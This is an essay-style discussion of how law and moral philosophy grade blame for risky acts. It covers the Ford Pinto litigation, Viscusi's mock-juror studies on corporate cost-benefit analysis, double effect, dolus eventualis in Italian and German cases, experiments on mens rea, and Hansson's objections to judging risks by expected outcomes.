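Simons, in *Negligence* (1999), uses two speeding drivers to show that the purpose of a risk can matter as well as the size of the benefit. Amy speeds to hospital because she reasonably believes that her child needs emergency care. Beatrice speeds to a business meeting because she reasonably believes that missing it would long delay a new health delivery system, and that several people might die as a result.

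Suppose Amy and Beatrice each have a 1-in-1,000 chance of killing a pedestrian. Amy raises her child's chance of survival by 20 percentage points, saving 0.2 expected lives. Beatrice has a 10% chance of preventing a delay that would kill four people, saving 0.4 expected lives. Judged only by expected lives saved, Beatrice has the better justification. Simons thinks many people would excuse only Amy.

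An economist could say that this reaction reflects a sensible rule. Medical emergencies are rare and easy to check, whereas many people overestimate the importance of their meetings, and a health project can often recover from one missed meeting. But Simons stipulates that Beatrice's belief is reasonable. If we still think she should slow down, we may be giving weight to Amy's special duty to her child or to the child's immediate need for help, neither of which is included in a total of expected lives.

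Simons still thinks that a driver has to balance reasons for and against a risk. In his view, this means only that the justification must be stronger when the harm is more likely or more serious, not that every reason must be measured by its effect on total welfare. He therefore rejects both the simple cost-benefit view and the view that safety can never be outweighed.

Simons considers several positions between those two. Someone who judges acts by their results could also consider how fairly risks are distributed. Someone who thinks some acts are wrong whatever their results could still allow exposing a person to risk for their own benefit, or allow large enough benefits to others to override the usual limits. Simons argues that the Hand formula can accommodate all of these positions because it specifies what to compare but not how to value it.

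Because of this flexibility, two juries could agree about everything that Amy and Beatrice knew and still disagree about Beatrice, and a list of relevant values without weights would not show that either jury was wrong. The economists' sum does give an answer, but many people reject that answer in Beatrice's case.

### What happened in the Ford Pinto case

The most famous example of summing in American tort law concerns the Ford Pinto, a cheap small car of the 1970s with its fuel tank behind the rear axle. According to the popular story, Ford found that it could prevent deadly fires for $11 a car, decided that paying for the deaths would be cheaper, and left the tank alone. Simons gives the figures behind the story:

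| | Number | Value or cost of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burn deaths prevented | 180 | $200,000 | $36.0 million |
| Serious burn injuries prevented | 180 | $67,000 | $12.1 million |
| Burned vehicles prevented | 2,100 | $700 | $1.5 million |
| **Total loss prevented** | | | **$49.5 million** |
| **Cost of the precaution** | 12.5 million vehicles | $11 | **$137.5 million** |

The figures are real, but the law professor Gary Schwartz showed in *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991) that Ford did not use them in deciding whether to strengthen the Pinto's tank. Ford calculated them in 1973, in response to a safety regulation that the government was considering. They covered all the vehicles sold in the United States in a typical year, including those of other companies, and fires after rollovers instead of rear-end collisions. The $200,000 for a life came from a federal agency. Overlawyered,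 a blog critical of personal-injury lawsuits, reports that Schwartz also pointed out that the memo did not consider what Ford might have to pay in damages.

These corrections do not clear Ford. As Simons points out, if it was negligent to put the tank there, Ford was liable for the resulting injuries even if strengthening the tank later would have cost too much.

In 1972 another car hit a Ford Pinto that had stopped on a California freeway. The Pinto caught fire, killing the driver, Lilly Gray, and burning her thirteen-year-old passenger, Richard Grimshaw, over 90% of his body. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.*, the jury awarded about $3.1 million in compensation for both victims and $125 million in punitive damages. The trial judge cut the punitive damages to $3.5 million, and an appeal court upheld that amount in 1981. The court thought the jury could find that Ford's managers knew from crash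 tests that the tank was dangerous and left it unchanged to save money. That is close to recklessness, and it does not depend on the rollover figures.

Indiana prosecuted Ford for reckless homicide after a van hit a Pinto from behind in 1978 and three teenage girls died in the fire. The state's law was newer than the car, so the trial mainly concerned whether Ford had recklessly failed to recall the cars or warn their owners in time. The jury acquitted Ford in 1980. The two verdicts are compatible, because the Indiana prosecutors had to prove a different failure, and to prove it beyond reasonable doubt.

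Atiq nevertheless treats the rollover figures as Ford's reasoning about the Pinto, and argues that Ford went wrong by considering only totals. He raises the value of a life to $1 million and finds an expected loss of about $17.50 per buyer, which is more than the $11 cost of the precaution. But at that value the usual formula also favours the precaution, because the total loss rises to about $194 million. The calculation therefore goes wrong because it sets a low value on a life, not because it adds up the losses.

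Comparing individuals would make a difference if some people faced much more danger than others. With the original values, the average expected loss was about $4 per vehicle. Someone who drove enough to face three times the average risk would have had an expected loss of about $12, more than the $11 cost even if the buyer paid all of it.

### Punishing companies for doing the sums

In *Corporate risk analysis* (2000), Viscusi tested whether jurors punish companies for weighing safety against cost. He gave 489 jury-eligible adults a written case about a car with a dangerous electrical system. In the main versions, the company could have prevented ten expected deaths by spending $40 million, or $400 per car, but did not. Participants learned that courts had already awarded $800,000 in compensation and that the company had since changed the design. They read standard instructions on punitive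 damages, then said whether they would award any, and how much.

Different groups read different accounts of how the company had made its decision. Viscusi (2002) added two more accounts in a follow-up with 206 people. Viscusi later summarised both studies:

| How the company decided | Favoured punitive damages | Median award |
|---|---|---|
| No analysis of costs and risks | 85% | $1 million |
| Analysis with a life valued at $800,000 | About the same | $3.5 million |
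| Analysis with a life valued at $3 million, as regulators did | No lower | $10 million |
| Follow-up: an engineer did an analysis, but the company ignored it | 89% | $3 million |
| Follow-up: the company explained how such analyses had improved safety | 76% | $1 million |

The safer design cost $4 million for each life saved. Regulators valued a life at $3 million, so by their figure the company was right not to adopt the design and was not even negligent. Yet the median award against the company that did this calculation was ten times higher than the award against the company that did none. In another version with no analysis, preventing a death would have cost only $1 million, so by the same figure the company clearly should have paid for the safer design. The median award in that version was still $1 million.

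The studies are limited because people answered individually, without hearing lawyers for each side or discussing the case with other jurors. The follow-up is also not an independent replication, because it had the same author and the same kind of written case. In a separate experiment, Viscusi found that mock jurors could not or would not follow a set of model instructions on punitive damages.

Viscusi thinks that hindsight distorts jurors' judgment because they compare a person's death with the small cost of making one car safer and forget the cars that never crashed. MacCoun, in *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, accepts the results of Viscusi's experiment for the sake of argument but doubts this explanation. Psychologists use "hindsight bias" to mean overestimating how predictable an event was after learning that it happened. Everyone in the experiment knew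 about the deaths, and Viscusi did not show that people who read about an analysis thought an accident had been more likely than the other participants did. MacCoun suggests that jurors might simply disagree with economists about what deserves blame. He also warns that experiments like this can show that a bias exists but not how large it is in real trials.

### Whether the jurors were wrong

Jurors who thought the company should have paid for the safer design had a good economic argument. Viscusi writes elsewhere that research at the time put the value of a life at about $7 million. By that figure, spending $4 million to save a life was well worth it, and the regulators' value of $3 million per life was too low.

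The same applies to a real case that helped prompt the experiment. In 1999 a Los Angeles jury awarded $4.8 billion in punitive damages against General Motors after six people suffered severe burns in a Chevrolet Malibu. A 1973 memo by an engineer valued a life at $200,000 and estimated that preventing fuel fires was worth only $2.20 per new car. According to the victims' lawyers, moving the fuel tank would have cost $8.59. Valuing a life at $7 million, Viscusi puts the benefit at $77 per car. One juror complained that people were "just like numbers" to the company and thought General Motors should have moved the tank. A cost-benefit analysis using Viscusi's figure would have supported moving it.

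The companies in the experiment also differed in what they knew, not only in whether they had done a calculation. The company without an analysis "did not believe" that the risk would be significant, while a company with one had an estimate of how many people would die. Jurors may have punished the second company more because it knew more, just as the law treats recklessness as worse than negligence.

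A juror might also suspect that a company that puts a price on death is estimating what the victims' families could win in court, and using court awards to value lives invites this suspicion. The Hand formula, by contrast, counts the whole loss, including harm for which nobody sues. Explaining how the company's analyses had improved safety may have reduced the suspicion, since the median award fell back to $1 million in that version. Even so, three-quarters of the participants still favoured punishment.

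None of this explains why the median award rose from $3.5 million to $10 million when the company valued lives more highly. Both companies knew about the danger, and the one that faced the higher award gave more weight to the people at risk. Viscusi suggests that participants treated the company's figure as a starting point and felt they had to exceed it. If so, the increase reflects an error in their reasoning.

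Punishing companies for analyzing risks can also encourage them not to look. Viscusi found no sign of systematic safety analysis in the 315-page report that General Motors commissioned on its faulty ignition switches, which caused at least thirteen deaths. The company had told employees to avoid the word "defect". He blames this partly on earlier verdicts, though fear of ordinary lawsuits could have had the same effect. He proposes letting companies keep an analysis out of court unless they choose to rely on it, provided they use the government's value of a life and adopt every precaution that passes the test. Courts could instead punish companies that avoid finding out about a danger, since they are doing what Hana did with her boiler.

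Even a perfect calculation would not show whether the people at risk had any say. If a company told buyers about the electrical fault and offered the safer design for another $400, those who declined would be accepting the risk to get a cheaper car. Their passengers would not have made that choice, and Richard Grimshaw had not made it either.

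## Intending harm, foreseeing it, and knowing it as a statistic

A company that sells a million cars can be practically certain that some of the buyers will die in them. On a literal reading of the Model Penal Code, the company causes those deaths knowingly, like a driver who keeps going when he is sure he will hit a pedestrian. Yet prosecutors don't charge carmakers with murder for selling ordinary cars, and hardly anyone thinks they should. The Code's upper grades depend on what people want and how sure they are of the result, and both are complicated measures of blame.

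### Why aiming at harm is worse

Under the Code, purposeful and knowing killings are both murder, so the distinction between purpose and knowledge matters mostly for other offences. Simons (2014), in *Punishment and Blame for Culpable Indifference*, mentions treason and helping someone else commit a crime, which often require purpose. A shopkeeper who knows what a customer plans to do with a knife, but sells it only to make the sale, may therefore not be an accomplice.

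Knowledge of a harmful result is a recent grade of blame. Shen, Hoffman and colleagues (2011), in *Sorting Guilty Minds*, report that the Babylonians already distinguished deliberate harm from accidents, but trace the first separate grade for unwanted, near-certain harm to an American treatise of the 1830s. In their example, a hunter wants to shoot a bird and doesn't want anyone dead. He is reckless if he fires over someone's head and hits the person, but he acts knowingly if he fires straight through the person to hit the bird.

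The usual argument for ranking purpose above knowledge is the doctrine of double effect, which grew out of Thomas Aquinas's discussion of self-defence. It holds that people may sometimes cause a harm they foresee when they could not permissibly cause the same harm on purpose. Lyons (2006), in *Balancing Acts*, lists four conditions:

- Apart from the harm, there is nothing wrong with the act.
- The harm is not what produces the good result.
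- The good result is important enough to justify the harm.
- The actor does not intend the harm, either for its own sake or as a means.

The standard example is a dying patient in severe pain. One doctor gives increasing doses of morphine for the pain, realising they may slow the patient's breathing and hasten death. Another gives a lethal dose of a barbiturate so that death ends the pain. Only the first doctor meets the conditions. (Lyons adds that morphine rarely kills such patients if doctors give it properly.) The US Supreme Court relied on this distinction in *Vacco v. Quill* (1997), when it allowed New York to ban assisted suicide while permitting risky pain relief. The Court contrasted acting "because of" a result with acting "in spite of" it.

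Lyons argues that people are most fully responsible for what they try to bring about, because they have chosen it and made it part of who they are. An aim also affects what someone does next. Ada will move her rubble to the other side of the alley if her enemy walks there. If the patient keeps breathing, the first doctor will be glad and will do nothing to stop it.

The main objection is that this difference disappears when the harm is certain. The legal scholar Glanville Williams wrote in 1958 that foreseeing a result as certain is the same as desiring or intending it. The hunter who shoots through a person can hardly defend himself by saying he only wanted the bird. Lyons replies that equating foreseen harm with intended harm would erase the law's distinction between negligence and intentional wrongs. That is a good answer to the view that we intend every foreseeable result of our acts,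 but Williams was writing about certainty. A legal system could follow him and still treat mere risks differently, as the Restatement does when it counts substantially certain results as intended. Lyons acknowledges in a footnote that he has not resolved the questions such results raise.

Everyday language doesn't clearly support double effect either. Joshua Knobe (2003) described a company chairman who approves a profitable programme knowing it will harm the environment, and says he doesn't care. Most people said he harmed the environment intentionally. When the programme would help the environment, most said he did not help it intentionally. The chairman wanted only profit in both cases, so people apparently weren't using "intentionally" to mean that he aimed at the result.

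Other critics, including the philosophers Judith Jarvis Thomson and T. M. Scanlon, deny that aims decide which acts are permissible. Suppose two doctors would give a patient the same dose of morphine, one to relieve the pain and the other hoping the patient will die so that he can inherit sooner. The patient needs the dose and should get it from whichever doctor is on duty. The second doctor's aim reveals something terrible about him, but it is no reason to leave the patient in pain. This objection weakens double effect as a guide to action, but the doctrine could still be used to rank blame among people who have already acted wrongly.

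Purpose makes the clearest difference when the harm is unlikely, as it was for Ada and Ben. As the harm becomes closer to certain, a person who doesn't aim to cause it looks more and more like one who does.

### A hundred building sites

A contractor planning a large project can predict from past accidents that some workers will die. Simons calls this statistical knowledge, meaning near-certainty that an activity will harm someone, without knowing whom or when. He thinks it is rarely enough to make someone a knowing wrongdoer. A person who drives 700,000 miles in a lifetime can expect to damage someone's property in at least one blameless accident, but has not committed the crime of knowingly destroying property. Similarly, Wal-Mart hires so many people that it can be sure some are undocumented, however carefully it screens them.

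The Code's definition of knowledge does not mention this distinction. The omission could matter because recklessness requires an unjustifiable risk, but "knowingly" has no such condition. A contractor who thinks a death is fairly likely can therefore answer a charge of manslaughter by showing that the project was worth the risk. If better records make him certain that someone will die, he literally meets the definition of murder and needs a separate defence, such as choice of evils. The Restatement's commentary avoids this result in tort by limiting the "substantially certain" test to harm to a particular victim, or to someone in a small group within a localised area.

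One reason to leave statistical knowledge out is that it depends heavily on scale. Suppose each of 100 building sites has an independent 5% chance of a fatal accident. If 100 contractors run one site each, none of them expects a death. If one contractor runs them all with the same precautions, the chance of at least one death is 99.4%. It would be odd to call this contractor a murderer and the others careful when they all took the same precautions at each site.

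Another explanation concerns how much danger each person faces. Simons would generally not presume that acting with statistical knowledge is wrong, but makes an exception where someone knowingly imposes a high, concentrated risk of serious harm on another person. We can test this by varying how a risk is spread:

| | Chance of at least one death | Expected deaths | Risk to each person |
|---|---|---|---|
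| One act with a 99% chance of killing one person | 99% | 0.99 | 99% |
| 1 million acts, each with a 1-in-a-million chance of killing a different person | 63% | 1 | 1 in a million |
| 4.6 million acts of the same kind | 99% | 4.6 | 1 in a million |
| 1 million bottles sold to different people, exactly one containing lethal poison | 100% | 1 | 1 in a million |

In the second row, a million independent chances of one in a million come to one expected death, but the probability that nobody dies is about 37% (0.999999 multiplied by itself a million times). Someone who performs all million acts is therefore not practically certain of causing a death. To be as certain as the person in the first row, he would have to perform about 4.6 million acts, and he should then expect more than four times as many deaths.

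Most people would judge the first row worse than the third if the acts in the third row were useful and careful, such as short drives to work, even though the third row has many more expected deaths. The concentration of risk helps to explain why. Road users can reasonably accept small risks from one another, but it would be unreasonable to ask anyone to accept a 99% chance of death so that someone else can get to work.

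The poisoned bottle is harder to explain this way. Suppose a drinks company learns that one bottle is poisoned but can't tell which, and ships the whole batch to avoid the expense of destroying it. The buyers are spread across the country and each faces a tiny risk, but most people would call the managers killers. Under the Restatement's limit, the company apparently would not be found to have intended the harm, although it could still be found reckless.

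One of the bottles is already deadly, so the managers are ignorant only of who will buy it, but that doesn't seem to explain the difference. A vaccine might kill one recipient in a million because of a hereditary condition that no test can detect. The person it will kill also already exists and is already vulnerable. If the disease would otherwise kill one person in a thousand, the vaccine prevents about a thousand deaths for each one it causes, and few people would object to selling it with a warning. The managers have no comparable reason to ship the bottles, and the buyers get nothing in return for the danger.

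The contrast between the driver and the contractor is partly due to how concentrated the risk is, and much of the rest is due to whether the risk is justified. Imposing a high risk on one person requires an extraordinary reason, which the driver lacks. An ordinary project can justify many small risks if the contractor takes proper care.

This still doesn't settle how to grade a contractor who takes no care. Suppose he leaves out cheap guard rails at all 100 sites, which creates the 5% risk at each. If he decides one site at a time, he seems to have been reckless a hundred times. If he bans guard rails everywhere in a single memo, that one act is practically certain to kill, so he would count as a knowing killer. The workers face the same danger in both cases, so grading by act is arbitrary. Grading by the risk to each worker avoids this problem, but then a company can be sure its bad policy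 will kill people without reaching the higher grade. That matters for any product with very many users, including AI systems.

### Accepting a death or trusting that it won't happen

Someone who risks another person's death can seem as bad as a murderer even if he isn't certain that death will result. Simons imagines a man who beats and tortures a victim for pleasure. The man knows he is endangering the victim's life but wants to keep him alive to prolong the torture. If the victim dies, the torturer has not killed purposely or knowingly, but he seems at least as culpable as many people who have. American courts can convict him of murder based on extreme indifference. Many European systems instead use *dolus eventualis*, under which foreseeing a possible death and accepting it counts as intention.

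German lawyers distinguish three forms of intention. A person may aim at a result, be sure of it, or foresee it as possible and accept it. The grade below is conscious negligence, in which the person foresees the possibility but seriously trusts, rather than vaguely hopes, that it won't happen. The Code would call both conscious negligence and the third form of intention recklessness if the risk was substantial and unjustifiable.

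If the passer-by dies, Ben's offence in German law depends on his attitude to the risk, which he put at 1 in 100 either way. If the court finds that he had resigned himself to killing someone, he is guilty of intentional homicide, with an ordinary minimum of five years in prison. If it finds that he trusted the alley would be empty, he is guilty of negligent homicide, with a maximum of five years. Acceptance is also enough for attempt in German law, so Ben could be guilty of attempted homicide even if nobody was there. Under the Code, he would be guilty only of endangerment.

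Simons calls acceptance a "notoriously vague and controversial" criterion. One traditional test, named after the German jurist Reinhard Frank, is whether the person would still have acted if certain of the result. Ben might well have used the stairs if he had known that someone would die, so he would count as merely negligent. But Simons's torturer would also count as merely negligent under this test, because he would have stopped if he had been certain of the death, which would have spoiled his plans.

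German courts do not require the defendant to welcome the result. In a leading case from 1955, two men wanted to rob an acquaintance. They decided against strangling him with a leather strap because it might kill him, and chose a sandbag instead. When the sandbag failed, they used the strap, and he died. The Federal Court of Justice held that they had accepted his death in the legal sense, even though they would have preferred him to live.

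Italy's highest court took up the same problem after a fire at a ThyssenKrupp steelworks in Turin killed seven workers in December 2007. The company was closing the plant and moving production to Terni, and the chief executive of its Italian business had put off spending on fire safety at Turin. In 2011 a trial court convicted him of intentional homicide on the basis of *dolus eventualis* and sentenced him to sixteen and a half years. An appeal court reduced the conviction to negligent homicide aggravated by conscious negligence. It reasoned that a serious fire would have cost the company far more than the delay could save, so a rational manager who foresaw the danger must have trusted that he could avoid it.

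The Court of Cassation upheld that classification in 2014. It held that *dolus eventualis* requires more than awareness of a risk and a willingness to run it. The person must have considered that pursuing a goal might cause the harm, and decided to accept the harm for the sake of that goal. Judges should decide whether the person did so from evidence such as how far the conduct departed from the rules, how long it lasted, how likely the harm was, and what the defendant stood to lose if the harm occurred. They can also use Frank's test as evidence. After the case returned to the appeal court, the chief executive's final sentence was nine years and eight months.

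German judges also had to consider a defendant's own losses in a street-racing case. One night in February 2016, two men raced their cars down the Kurfürstendamm, a major shopping street in Berlin, running several red lights. One of them drove into a junction at about 160 km/h or more, hit a car that had a green light and killed its 69-year-old driver. A Berlin court convicted both men of murder in 2017. The Federal Court of Justice quashed the verdicts in 2018, partly because the trial court had dated the intention to kill to a moment when it was too late to avoid the crash. The trial court had also relied on the idea that drivers of powerful cars feel as safe as in a tank, without showing that this was true.

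At a retrial in 2019, the court again convicted both men of murder. It found that the driver who hit the car had foreseen much earlier that he would crash into crossing traffic, and had thought such a crash would be far more dangerous to others than to himself. The Federal Court of Justice upheld his conviction and life sentence in 2020. It quashed the other man's conviction because the evidence did not show a joint plan to kill, but at a third trial he was convicted of attempted murder and sentenced to thirteen years.

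The courts in the two cases used similar reasoning but reached opposite results. A disaster would have been bad for the chief executive as well as the workers, and bad for the racer as well as the other driver. The Italian courts took this as a sign that the executive trusted it wouldn't happen, while the German courts eventually concluded that the racer had discounted the danger to himself. Both conclusions are plausible, but perhaps neither man had a settled attitude to a death before it happened. A person who avoids thinking through the worst outcome has neither accepted it nor seriously trusted that it won't occur. The theory also favours optimists, since a careless manager who always expects things to turn out well will more often be guilty only of negligence.

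### Whether jurors can tell the grades apart

American juries also have to sort defendants by state of mind, usually without explaining their verdicts. Early experiments on whether people can do this gave conflicting results. Shen and colleagues describe one from 1992 in which 46 undergraduates could reliably distinguish only the two extremes, intent and negligence. Giving them legal definitions did not help. In studies that Paul Robinson and John Darley published in 1995, participants assigned more punishment for each more serious grade, as the Code assumes. But they saw every version of the same story together, so they could easily tell which detail was supposed to matter.

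Shen and colleagues designed their own experiments to avoid this problem. They wrote 30 short stories about a man named John, each in five versions: purposeful, knowing, reckless, negligent and blameless. In one story, John drops planks on a bike trail and two cyclists crash. Each story had three sentences, and only the middle one changed between versions. Each participant read one version of every story, with six stories for each state of mind.

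The project recruited 1,326 Americans from 47 states through an online survey company. In the main experiments, they did the following:

| Task | Participants |
|---|---|
| Rate punishment from 0 to 9, without legal definitions | 196 |
| Rate punishment after reading the definitions once | 96 |
| Rate punishment with the definitions always on the screen | 97 |
| Identify John's state of mind | 201 |
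| Practise identifying states of mind, then rate punishment | 150 |

Most of the others rated blame instead of punishment, and the results followed the same pattern. Even without the definitions, people regularly distinguished purposeful, negligent and blameless conduct. They could not reliably separate knowing from reckless conduct, and still had difficulty when given the definitions. Under the Code, that distinction could determine whether a homicide is murder or manslaughter.

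Simons suggests that ordinary people may not see why believing a risk is higher should decide who is more culpable. This fits his view that other differences often matter more. He thinks a manufacturer that studies a design carefully but slightly misjudges the balance of benefits and risks is less culpable than one that skips safety research to rush to market, even though the first knows more about the danger.

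The wording of the stories may also have contributed. In the knowing versions, John might be "almost positive" that harm would follow. In some reckless versions he realised that it was "very likely", and in others he was conscious of the likelihood but "simply doesn't care". "Very likely" describes a risk not far short of certainty, and "simply doesn't care" adds callousness, which many people would punish severely however likely the harm was. Nine criminal law professors who tested the stories beforehand matched 84% of them to the intended category. Participants might have found it easier to distinguish recklessness from knowledge if the reckless John had faced a 1-in-100 risk, as Ben did.

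Experiments by Jones, Ginther and colleagues in *The Language of Mens Rea* (2014) suggested that people's ability to separate knowledge from recklessness depends partly on how the states of mind are described. "Mens rea", Latin for "guilty mind", is the legal term for the mental part of a crime. The finding is a reason to improve jury instructions before abolishing the distinction. *Contrasting Guilty Minds* examines whether people understand "knowingly" differently when they can compare it with "recklessly". If they do, a jury's verdict could depend on which charges the prosecutor puts before it.

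A further set of six studies, *Decoding Guilty Minds* (2018), looked at knowledge of facts rather than of results, such as whether a person carrying a briefcase knows that it contains drugs. People with little or no training applied the Code's grades largely as its drafters assumed. But although they could tell recklessness from knowledge, they often thought recklessness was enough for punishment where the law usually requires knowledge.

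Vilares and colleagues (2017) tested whether the two states differ in the brain. They scanned 40 people who were deciding whether to carry a suitcase through a checkpoint in a game. Sometimes the participants knew that the suitcase contained contraband, and sometimes they knew only that it might. A machine-learning program could use the scans to predict with considerable accuracy which situation a person was in. Jones, Montague and Yaffe, in *Detecting Mens Rea in the Brain*, stress that the program succeeded only when participants learned the chance of contraband before the chance of a search.

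The experiment is evidence that certainty and awareness of risk can be different mental states, even if jurors find them hard to tell apart. It doesn't show that certainty deserves more blame, since brain activity also differs between many states that are morally alike. A court also couldn't use the method to find out what a defendant had been thinking, because the scans were taken while people made their choices, and a trial takes place long afterwards.

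## What graded fault shows against judging risk by outcomes

Ada, Ben and Cora each created a 1-in-100 risk of killing a passer-by, but the law blames Ada most and Cora least. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson thinks differences like these reveal a gap in the standard way of valuing risks. In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on risk, he compares two people on top of a high building. One throws a brick at a person below, and the other throws a brick without making sure nobody is there. Hansson writes that the moral difference between these acts "is not obviously expressible in a probability calculus".

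The comparison mixes intention with danger, because someone who aims at a person is usually more likely to hit one. To separate them, suppose the first thrower is a poor shot with a 1-in-20 chance of killing his target, and the second has a 1-in-20 chance of killing somebody he hasn't seen. The expected harm is the same, but most people would still think the first act was worse.

### The mixture appraisal problem

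Moral philosophers have mostly discussed acts whose results are certain, and have left risk to decision theorists. The philosophers say how good or bad each outcome is, and the decision theorists multiply those values by probabilities. A risky act then counts as a mixture of its possible outcomes:

value of the act = p₁V₁ + p₂V₂ + …

Each V is the moral value of one possible outcome, and p is its probability. The encyclopedia article *Risk Ethics* explains that this method assumes that if we know the values of X and Y, we can work out the value of a 70% chance of X combined with a 30% chance of Y. Hansson's mixture appraisal problem is whether we can. *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (Hansson 2004) calls this the causal dilution problem and concludes that the calculation lacks some of the information it needs.

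He thinks we also need to know who is imposing the risk on whom, with what intention, and whether the people at risk agreed to it. It matters, for instance, whether someone risks his own life or a neighbour's to make a fortune, even if the chance of a death is the same.

In another of Hansson's examples, gas is leaking in a chemical factory. If the managers send in the only competent repairman, he has a 90% chance of dying. If they release the gas instead, 10,000 people nearby each face a 1-in-1,000 chance of death. The expected number of deaths is 0.9 if he goes in and ten if they release the gas, but Hansson says that a rational manager may refuse to send him. His conclusion is hard to accept with so many more lives at stake. But if the repairman volunteered, most of the objection to sending him would disappear, even though everyone's chance of dying would be the same.

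Simons doubts that risk usually needs moral principles of its own. He takes the case of a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. If the brakes instead have only a 10% chance of failing on either track, the choice is between 0.5 and 0.1 expected deaths, and the same considerations still seem to decide it. Intention also seems to matter in the same way at every level of risk. Deliberately exposing civilians to a small danger is harder to justify than exposing them to it as a side effect of attacking a military target, just as deliberately killing them is harder to justify than killing them as a side effect.

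If Simons is right about this, the brick case does not reveal a special problem with multiplying by probabilities, because the values of the outcomes leave out intention even when the outcomes are certain. To show that multiplying is itself a mistake, Hansson needs a moral factor that appears only when there is risk. One candidate is the wrong of endangering people who then come to no harm.

### The argument against actual results

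The legal grades allow us to state the objection more exactly. Against someone who judges a risky act only by what happened, it runs as follows:

1. If actual results alone determined how we should judge a risky act, acts with the same results would deserve the same judgment.
2. On evenings when the alley is empty, Ada, Ben and Cora produce the same result, which is a heap of rubble and nobody hurt.
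3. The law still holds Ada guilty of attempted murder, Ben guilty of reckless endangerment and Cora guilty of nothing.
4. At least part of that difference reflects what they deserve.
5. Therefore actual results alone do not determine how we should judge a risky act.

The claim about what they deserve needs the most support, because laws can be unjust. Under *Caldwell*, English courts convicted children for missing dangers they may have been unable to see. But the argument can hold even if some legal distinctions are unfair, because it requires only that Ada, who hoped to kill a man and missed, deserves more blame than Cora, who didn't think of the people who use the alley. Someone can accept this without knowing any law. The law is evidence that the reaction is widespread and old, since even the Babylonians distinguished deliberate harm from accidents.

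Philosophers use the term actualism for the view that a risky choice should be judged by its actual outcome. Hansson tests it on an engineer who must decide whether to reinforce a bridge before a single, very heavy load crosses it. Without reinforcement, the bridge has a 50% chance of collapsing. She leaves it alone and it holds, so by the actualist standard she made the right decision. Simons gives two similar examples. By this standard, someone who speeds to a business meeting to close a deal is justified if they happen to hit nobody. A parent reasonably speeds to hospital with a very sick child and damages some property, but the speeding is unjustified if the child would have been fine anyway.

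Actualists can reply that "right" means whatever would in fact have been best, and that people need a different standard for making decisions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* discusses an example by the philosopher Frank Jackson that shows how much actualists concede with this reply. Jill, a doctor, can treat a patient's minor skin complaint with one of three drugs. Drug A will relieve the complaint but not cure it. One of drugs B and C will cure it completely and the other will kill the patient, but Jill cannot tell which is which.

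Jill should prescribe drug A, although she can be certain that it is not the best drug. We would blame her for prescribing B or C even if she happened to pick the cure. So Jill cannot use actualism to decide what to do, and it does not explain when we would blame her. It could still be a correct account of which act would have been best, but that does not help us judge people who take risks.

### The argument against expected results

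Jill's case is easy to judge by expected results. Suppose a cure is worth 100, partial relief 90 and the patient's death −100. Drug A then has an expected value of 90, and B and C each have an expected value of zero.

Using expected results also makes sense when similar choices come up often. Hansson imagines a region where compulsory seat belts would cut expected road deaths from 400 a year to 300. With so many accidents, chance variation largely averages out, so about a hundred more people a year will actually survive.

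The argument against judging only by expected results therefore has to use acts that are equally dangerous:

1. If expected results alone determined how we should judge a risky act, acts with the same possible results at the same probabilities would deserve the same judgment.
2. Ada, Ben and Cora's acts had the same possible results at the same probabilities.
3. The law grades Ada's fault above Ben's, and Ben's above Cora's.
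4. At least part of that ranking reflects what they deserve.
5. Therefore expected results alone do not determine how we should judge a risky act.

On the evidence available to the actors, each of the three acts had an expected harm of 0.01 deaths. By the actors' own beliefs, the figure was 0.01 for Ada and Ben but zero for Cora, because she never thought about the danger.

Judging risk by people's own beliefs ranks Ben above Cora, as the law does. But it also makes Cora's act look perfectly safe and ranks Ada level with Ben. No choice of probability gives the law's ranking of all three. Even Alexander and Ferzan also have to judge people's reasons.

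### Blaming people and choosing acts

A consequentialist can accept this conclusion but say it concerns only blame. On this view, expected value determines which acts are right, and the grades of fault measure how much blame people deserve for the wrong ones. Dev's act had good expected results, so he did nothing wrong. Ada, Ben and Cora each endangered somebody for almost no benefit, so all three acted wrongly, and their states of mind affect only how much we should blame them.

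This fits both the law and the case of the two doctors well, where the patient should get the morphine even from the doctor who hopes to inherit.

The separation is less clear for negligence and recklessness. Both terms already imply that the risk was unjustified, as Simons points out about negligence, so a jury must judge the act before it can assess this kind of blame.

That is a good objection to treating blame purely as a tool for improving behaviour. Even if calling Dev negligent would make other builders keep their roofs clear, it would still be false, because he had a sufficient reason to take the risk. But a consequentialist can agree that we must judge the act before blaming the person, and then judge the act by its expected value. The economists' reading of the Hand formula does this. Simons's point connects blame with wrongness, but it doesn't show that anything besides expected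 results makes a risk wrong.

He also thinks a person's purpose can affect whether a risk is justified. Alice drives close to a pedestrian for the thrill of endangering him. Betty drives just as close because she can't avoid it while taking her sick child to hospital. Alice's risk is much harder to justify, but an economist would reach the same verdict because Betty's trip does much more good.

The comparison is fairer if Alice also has a sick child in the car and must take the same road, but makes the trip only for the thrill. As with the two doctors, her purpose seems to affect how much we should blame her, but not whether she should go.

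The grades of fault therefore do not refute expected value as a guide to which risks people should take. Cases like the repairman's are a better objection, as is the view that people have a right not to be endangered without a justification they could accept. But anyone who defends expected value this way concedes that the expected results of a risky act don't determine how much to blame the person who did it.

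### Counting the state of mind as a result

We could instead keep a single calculation and describe the outcomes more fully. An outcome might be "nobody was hurt, but Ada was trying to kill someone". In an earlier version of his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Risk* (2007), Hansson accepted that a calculation could capture everything morally relevant if we defined outcomes this broadly. Philosophers call rewriting a moral theory in this way "consequentialising" it. In *The Asymmetry Argument*, Peterson (2008) defends the claim that every moral theory can be consequentialised, including theories about rights, duties and virtues.

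Suppose a death counts as −100, so a 1-in-100 chance of causing one counts as −1. We could then add −3 if the actor was trying to kill, −1 if they consciously disregarded the risk, and −0.5 if they carelessly failed to notice it. Ada's act scores −4, Ben's −2 and Cora's −1.5, the same order in which the law ranks their blame.

This works only because the extra numbers were chosen to produce that order. Other numbers would make Cora the worst of the three, and the calculation gives no reason to prefer one set to another. Defenders can answer that the numbers need not explain anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on uncertainty points out that "utility" in such a calculation can represent the strength of our reasons, whatever they are, rather than how good an outcome is.

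Such a calculation can still help us check whether our judgments are consistent, but it no longer supports the claim that only results matter. Anyone who counts Ada's wish to kill as one of the results of her act has accepted that her state of mind matters, and has only broadened the meaning of "result".

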